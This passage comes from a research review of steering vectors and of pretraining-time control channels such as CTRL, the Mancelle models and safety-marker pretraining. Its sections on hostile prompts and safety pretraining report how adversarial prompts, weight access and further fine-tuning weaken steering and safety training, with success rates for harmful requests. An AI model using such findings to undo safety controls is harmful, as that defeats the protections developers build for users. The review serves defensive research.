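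For models whose training data are secret, the team tried membership inference, which estimates whether a model was trained on a given example. One clue is the probability the model assigns to the response. In Tülu, vectors from the highest-ranked examples scored only 0.009 to 0.014 higher than vectors from random examples in the same pool, depending on the ranking method. The 95% interval for even the largest gain included zero. Random examples already scored 0.966, which left little room for improvement. In Llama, the highest-ranked examples scored 0.058 to 0.454 lower than random ones.

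The choice of dataset therefore mattered far more than whether the model had been trained on it. These experiments used fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether examples from the pretraining text would give a better vector for a base model.

### Larger models

Pythia's matched models are well suited to testing the effect of size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports results for five of them on 23 concepts.

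| Parameters | Average rise in target probability | Concepts with accessibility above 0.1 | Correlation between accessibility and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.011 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 0.038 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.030 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.037 | 9 | 0.86 |

The smallest model responded least to steering, but the response did not rise steadily with size after that, and the 410-million-parameter model responded about as strongly as the largest. The paper states that the number of steerable concepts grows with size, but it counts a concept as steerable if its accessibility is above 0.1, so this growth is predicted from accessibility rather than measured by steering.

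Accessibility predicted steerability better in larger Pythia models, but the same may not be true of other measures. In the study by Bhattarai and Alhanai, the signal-to-noise ratio had a lower rank correlation with steerability in the larger model of every family. In Gemma 3, for example, the correlation was 0.79 in the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.65 in the one with 12 billion.

There is less evidence about side effects. The accessibility study measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, longer steering vectors caused larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Steering had a larger intended effect for the same amount of side effect when the concept was more accessible, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. These models had between 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, so comparing them is little evidence about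 the effect of size.

The largest model in these studies of variation and prediction had 14 billion parameters. Steering can work in larger models, as the tool-call experiment on Llama-3.1 70B showed. Anthropic researchers also found directions for 171 emotion concepts that affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither result shows whether steering becomes more reliable with size, or whether a forecast from a small model would hold for a larger one.

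### Forecasts from an early checkpoint

The studies of agreement, accessibility and signal-to-noise ratio all used finished models. Among the studies of checkpoints, the Intervention Detector comes closest to a forecast, but in Crystal its clearest signal usually did not appear before steering succeeded. Accessibility would be easy to test in the same way on Pythia's public checkpoints.

A forecast made early in pretraining may hold for later checkpoints. Accessibility in one model predicted steering in another with correlations of 0.64 to 0.88, so much of what makes a concept steerable seems to be shared across models. Two checkpoints of the same model should share even more, at least once the main features have formed.

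A low score early in training is harder to interpret, because the model may simply not have learned the concept yet. Accessibility also depends on the readout, which was still changing in early Pythia checkpoints. A forecast made that early could therefore miss a concept that becomes steerable later.

The OLMo-3 results allow a rough check of whether early steering predicts later steering. At 12.6 billion tokens, impoliteness was the easiest trait to steer and humour had no vector, and they still ranked first and last in the finished base model. But sycophancy was far ahead at one point in between, and the final Instruct model's own vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness had nearly the same effect. Four traits are also too few to measure how well early steering predicts later steering.

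A proper test would cover at least 20 traits and compute each measure at checkpoints throughout pretraining. It would then compare the forecasts with steering results in the finished base model and the post-trained model. The early checkpoint would also have to predict better than a small finished model, which a developer can use before training starts. Accessibility in Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted which concepts could be steered in Llama-3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

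## Building a control channel into pretraining

Developers can pretrain a model with a conditioning signal, such as a tag for a text's source or quality, instead of waiting to find out which behaviours they can steer in the finished model. The model will learn to use the signal if it helps to predict the text.

### Control codes, quality labels and web addresses

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and Reddit forums. They began every training sequence with a control code that named its source. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, whereas CTRL learns p(x | c), the probability of the text given the code c. Given the prompt "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with screaming and a spider when the code was for horror stories, and a four-star product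 review when the code was for reviews. Some training pages came with their web addresses, so users could also invent an address to suggest a topic or a date.

A code that identifies a text's source does not show whether a particular sentence in it is acceptable. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before text that scored above a threshold and a different marker before the rest. To get acceptable text from the finished model, they started the prompt with the "good" marker.

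Conditioning can also make pretraining more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text, then left the addresses out at the end of training so the model would also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%, and adding a suitable address to the prompt reduced harmful output. They did not study how post-training affects this kind of control.

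In all of these models, the signal is part of the same stream of tokens as the text, and it gives only a source or a verdict of good or bad. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave their Mancelle models a detailed description of each passage through a separate channel.

### How context changes an ordinary model's predictions

Castillo and colleagues explain the purpose of the channel with a training corpus from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model does not receive the source f, so it has to infer it from the context. Its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

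p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Suppose the next word is "I" 1% of the time in Wikipedia text and 11% of the time in Reddit text. If the context so far makes Wikipedia 90% likely, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. A few chatty sentences might reduce the probability of Wikipedia to 20%. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%, and its writing drifts towards the style of a forum.

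Whoever writes the context can therefore change what kind of text the model produces. A model that receives the source as an input does not need to infer it. If the user sets the source to Wikipedia, the probability of "I" in this example stays at 1% despite the chatty sentences.

Fixing the source does not remove all influence of the context, because the context also appears in the first factor of the equation. A Wikipedia article that quotes a forum post would still make "I" more likely. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a model resists a misleading context.

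### How Mancelle receives its signal

The larger Mancelle model has about 3 billion parameters and the smaller one has 412 million. The team prepared 54 billion tokens of educational web pages for the larger model.

1. They cut each document into segments of 128 tokens, as counted by Google's Gemma models.
2. They ran each segment on its own through the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its activations as 65,536 features. For every feature they kept the highest activity anywhere in the segment.
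3. They discarded features that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, with another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judging their quality. They then grouped features with similar meanings and selected 844 groups, or units, that covered the corpus well.
4. For each segment, they drew up to 48 of its most active units as positive signals and up to 48 other units as negative signals. The numbers varied at random so that the model would not depend on a fixed amount of information.

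Mancelle has two stacks of transformer layers. The encoder reads the selected units, and the decoder writes the text. Every decoder layer can draw on the encoder's output, but nothing flows back to the encoder. The text can therefore affect how the decoder uses that output, but cannot change the output itself.

During training, the signal describes a segment that already exists. When Mancelle generates new text, there is no such segment, so the decoder also learns to predict which units will be active next. Without steering, it uses these predictions as the signal. To steer it, the user mixes in a target signal at a strength from 0 to 6. At 6, the target completely replaces the predictions.

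The user can make a target from example texts with and without a concept by taking the difference of means in units rather than activations. The user can also start from a one-sentence description of the concept. Matching this sentence to the descriptions of the units gives a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with targets made from examples. Adding a small trained correction raises the similarity to 0.41 on concepts the correction was not trained on.

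Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that steering directly with sparse autoencoder features worked poorly. Mancelle instead uses these features only to label the training text, and the decoder learns from scratch how to respond to the labels.

### Why the model learns to use the signal

Let C be the context, Y the coming segment and F the signal. The entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the segment that remains when only the context is known. No model that ignores the signal can achieve a lower average loss than this. For a model that uses the signal, the limit is H(Y | C, F). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

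I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

This difference is the information about the coming text that the signal adds to the context. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can go below the first limit only if its predictions depend on the signal. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the decoder to use the channel whenever the difference is greater than zero.

Suppose there are only two possible continuations, one about loans and one about frogs, and the context makes them equally likely. The uncertainty is then 1 bit, and the model can eliminate it by using a signal that identifies the topic. If the context already makes loans 99% likely, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the model gains little from the signal.

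In most documents, the earlier text gives strong clues about the topic, so the signal adds little. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations, so that text about mortgages might be followed by text about frogs. At such a cut, the signal is the best available clue to what comes next. The negative signals there are units that the original continuation would have activated strongly but the new one does not.

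To test splicing, the team also pretrained a small model without it. Splicing increased steering at the highest strength by about 12% and left fluency unchanged. Mancelle's responsiveness therefore comes mostly from the rest of the method.

The proof applies to signals that accurately describe the coming text. Mancelle's own predictions come from the context and add no new information, so Castillo and colleagues do not expect them to lower the loss during ordinary generation. A user's target may call for something that the context makes unlikely. The proof shows why the decoder learns to depend on the signal, but it does not show that the decoder will follow such a target.

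### Steering strength and writing quality

The researchers tested the larger model on 100 AxBench concepts, with ten ordinary requests per concept. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each reply from 0 to 2 on AxBench's three scales (concept, relevance and fluency).

Pythia-2.8B was the comparison model closest to Mancelle in size and amount of training. The team fine-tuned it on the same conversations as Mancelle, leaving out about 361,000 steered conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had worked an unrelated concept into its replies. They also trained two versions of Pythia with the steered conversations included and the concept stated in the prompt, either as an instruction or as a list of Mancelle's units with a level for each. The other comparison model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is stronger and had far more training. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest concept score.

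| Model | Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | signal from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA, trained for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | extra fine-tuning, instruction in prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
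| Pythia-2.8B | extra fine-tuning, units in prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

(Results from Castillo and colleagues.)

Mancelle steered much better than a steering vector did in Pythia. The vector reached a similar score only by making the text incoherent. Mancelle also introduced the concepts about as strongly as a prompt did in Qwen, and the difference of 0.11 could be due to chance. Qwen wrote much more fluently, but it was pretrained on over 10 trillion tokens, while Mancelle was pretrained on about 500 billion, from many passes over 54 billion tokens. Qwen's better writing is therefore little evidence that the channel makes text less fluent.

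Pythia's score of 1.61 after extra fine-tuning is the hardest result to reconcile with the case for early intervention. This version had no control channel in pretraining, yet it expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle and slightly more fluently. Castillo and colleagues point out that the test favours Pythia, because its instructions followed the same template in training and testing. Mancelle learned from signals extracted from the reply but was tested with signals made from other texts or from a description. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the result still shows that post-training can produce strong steering without special pretraining.

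Mancelle's concept score rose only from 0.27 without steering to 0.37 at a steering strength of 3. It then climbed to 0.57, 1.00 and 1.31 at strengths of 4, 5 and 6. Over the same range, a combined score for relevance and fluency fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. The effect was strongest when the target had completely replaced the model's own predictions.

A high concept score also does not mean a reply is accurate. One request asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, with loans and mortgages as the target concept. At full strength, Mancelle gave a nonsensical answer that clearly expressed the concept, classing the beef among "high-risk, high-frequency trading assets" and comparing its buyers to lenders.

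Three people scored 150 replies without knowing how they had been produced. Their scores matched the judge's exactly 60% of the time for the concept, 53% for relevance and 42% for fluency. The three agreed with one another 54%, 35% and 59% of the time, respectively. The judge's averages are good enough to detect large differences between methods, but not small ones in fluency.

### Resistance to hostile prompts

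Castillo and colleagues also tested whether hostile text in a request could suppress a concept while leaving the reply fluent. The table shows the concept scores for 50 concepts before and after the hostile text was added. Mancelle's signal was made from examples.

| Test | Mancelle-3B | Pythia, extra fine-tuning with instruction in prompt | Qwen2.5-3B, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees only replies, first method | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.24 → 0.32 |
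| Attacker sees only replies, second method | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.22 → 0.27 |
| Attacker can also use the model's weights | 1.30 → 1.06 | 1.66 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

Mancelle preserved the concept best, keeping between 81% and 96% of its score. The fine-tuned Pythia lost a larger share in every test, although it still scored higher than Mancelle after the first. Prompting in Qwen was easy to undo, as we would expect when the steering instruction and the hostile text arrive through the same channel.

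In these tests, Mancelle ran at full strength and used the target in place of its own predictions. The researchers warn that when the model relies on its predictions, hostile text might change them and so influence the signal indirectly. They expect such an attack to require access to the model's weights. The channel also gives no special protection against someone who can alter the activations directly. Such tampering weakened Mancelle about as much as it weakened other steering methods.

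The concepts in these tests were subjects such as rental services and electrical circuits. Keeping a subject in a reply is different from refusing a harmful request, and the experiments do not show that the channel would make refusals equally hard to suppress.

### The comparison with matched models

Mancelle-3B and Pythia-2.8B differ in their pretraining text, amount of training, architecture and tokeniser, any of which could cause a difference between them. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained two small decoder-only models, which have no encoder, on the same documents as the 412-million-parameter Mancelle. One has 399 million parameters, close to Mancelle's total. The other has the same decoder as Mancelle but only 286 million parameters, because it lacks the encoder and its connections, which make up about 30% of Mancelle's parameters. The two controls gave similar results, and the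 table shows those for the larger one.

| Model | Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M | signal from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| 399M control | difference of means | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 399M control | LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 399M control | prompting | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Mancelle steered far more strongly than any control method that kept the text readable. The documents and model sizes were nearly the same, so neither can explain the difference. This comparison is the best evidence that the conditional training itself worked.

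The matched experiment is less informative about resistance. After the hostile prompts, Mancelle's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method in the 399-million-parameter control ended above 0.83. But the controls started with lower scores and kept about as large a share of them as Mancelle did. The small-model results are therefore evidence of stronger steering, but not of steering that is proportionally harder to remove.

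The controls still differ from Mancelle in some ways. The published settings list no splicing for the controls, and a weight decay of 0.2 for the 399-million-parameter control but 0 for Mancelle. Han and colleagues found that weight decay affects how much a model gains from fine-tuning, so this difference could matter. The lack of splicing probably did not disadvantage the controls, because splicing seemed to make such models harder to steer in a separate test.

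The small-scale study also lacks the strongest baseline from the larger one. The team fine-tuned the control on the same mixture as Mancelle, including the steered conversations, but apparently without giving it the concepts behind them. The control may have learned only that replies sometimes turn to unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning it with each concept in the prompt, as they did with Pythia, would show how much of Mancelle's advantage depends on pretraining. Training a model with the units as ordinary tokens in its text, as in CTRL, would show whether the separate encoder is necessary.

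Mancelle's advantage in steering came with a clear loss of ability at this size. It scored 23.4% on ARC-Easy and 20.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the control scored 35.8% and 30.0%. Guessing would give about 25% on either test. The 3-billion-parameter model was closer to Pythia, scoring 55.0% to Pythia's 59.6% on ARC-Easy and 35.0% to 38.6% on MMLU. Castillo and colleagues attribute these smaller losses to the repeated training data. Repetition can't easily explain the larger gap between the small models, because the control trained on the same documents for the same number of steps.

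### Does starting earlier give firmer control?

Castillo and colleagues argue that developers should build control in early, but they did not vary when the channel was introduced. They gave every Mancelle model its channel from the start of pretraining and compared having the channel with not having it. Evidence on timing comes mainly from safety research, which has used a much simpler signal.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a special marker inserted at 5% of the positions in harmful text, so the models learned to predict the marker in such text. To control a reply, they kept several possible continuations at once. At every step, they discarded the half most likely to be followed immediately by the marker, then chose the most probable of the rest.

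They compared this with adding the marker only during instruction tuning. They then trained both models further on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that had learned the marker in pretraining, and about 30% of the time against the other model.

The two models probably differed in more than the marker, so the comparison is better evidence for the whole method than for starting early. The early model's 8% matches the result for the complete method, which also included rewritten harmful pages, examples of refusal and moral lessons in the pretraining data. The model with the late marker had ordinary pretraining. In a separate series of tests, the extra data alone reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The early model had also seen the marker in far more text.

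In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They pretrained three models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same set of interventions at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, each model saw only text rated safe. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point worked best.

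| Test | Best start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, base and instruction-tuned models | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after training on mathematics | about 20% |
| Steering with the marker, same three kinds of model | 0% |
| Steering with the marker, under optimised hostile prompts | 20% or 60% |
| Separating safe from harmful text with a linear probe | 0% |

(Results from Sam and colleagues.)

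Starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining was best for steering with the marker in most tests, and it also made harmful text easier to separate from safe text in the activations. For ordinary generation, starting later was usually better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety training more deeply after it has learned basic language and facts, while the marker benefits from more time to become linked with harmful text. They did not test either explanation.

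The models that started earlier also trained on the interventions for longer. Those that started at 0% trained on 600 billion tokens with the interventions in the mixture, those that started at 20% on 480 billion, and those that started at 60% on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more intervention data did not always make a model safer. That is a good answer for ordinary generation, where the longest exposure was not the best, but not for steering with the marker, where the earliest start and longest exposure gave the best results.

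Even for the marker, the advantage of an early start disappeared when the researchers optimised hostile prompts against each model. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these prompts better. An early start can therefore give more precise control under normal conditions without making that control harder to defeat.

Starting early did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe text only. Much of this difference came from one trivia test, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that the safe text lacked.

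Training on safe text alone produced the least safe base model. Similarly, Maini and colleagues had found that limiting pretraining to the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8% after the mathematics training. Models seem to avoid a kind of text better if they have seen it with a label or an explanation. This favours conditioning over filtering, whatever the best starting point.

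Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing their markers only after ordinary pretraining. During the first 100 million tokens of this extra training, the models became less capable and followed the intended preferences less well. A temporary drop while a model learns new markers is not evidence that the markers will control it less well at the end of training.

The early onset of trait vectors in OLMo-3 shows when steering can begin, but it doesn't show how long the effects of training at that point last, so it doesn't settle the question either. A proper test would train several models on the same number of labelled tokens, early in pretraining for some and late for others, and then give them all the same post-training. For Mancelle, researchers could attach the encoder to copies of the model from different points in one run and train each copy on the same amount of conditioned text.

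### Costs and objections

Labelling the text takes a lot of computation and storage. For Mancelle-3B it took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and the labelled data filled 2.7 terabytes. The share of computation was this low only because the team reused the same labelled text for many passes. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Developers who train on trillions of tokens rarely want to repeat a small corpus that often, so they would need a labelling method that uses less computation.

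Developers also have to choose the signals before they know what they will want to control. A vocabulary of 844 units is much more flexible than a marker for harm, and users can combine units to approximate a new concept. But the units cover only concepts that Gemma's features captured and that developers kept when selecting units. If an important distinction is missing, developers have to label the data and pretrain again to add it to the signal. Revising a steering vector or a prompt takes far less work.

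The description interface also handles prohibitions poorly. When the researchers described a concept as something to avoid, the model moved towards it, presumably because the description still matched the same units. A user who relied on plain-language prohibitions could therefore get the opposite of what they asked for. Reversing the positive signal worked much better.

All of these results come from small models, with at most about 3 billion parameters. A larger model can infer more from the context, so the signal would add less, and training would push the model less to learn it. But a larger model might also respond to the units more precisely. There are no results from larger Mancelle models to show which effect would be stronger.

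Post-training is the strongest alternative to intervening in pretraining, because it is easy to repeat and often works well. In *Safety Pretraining*, all the models, including those with ordinary pretraining, resisted nearly every harmful request immediately after safety tuning. They differed only after the additional training on mathematics. For a developer who controls all later training and can repeat the safety tuning, the benefit of intervening early may be small. Early intervention matters more for open models, which other people can fine-tune.

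Mancelle also depends on post-training. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 536 million tokens of conversation, and 29% of the conversations had replies steered towards unrelated concepts. They did not report how well the channel worked in the base model before this, so the published scores measure pretraining and post-training together.
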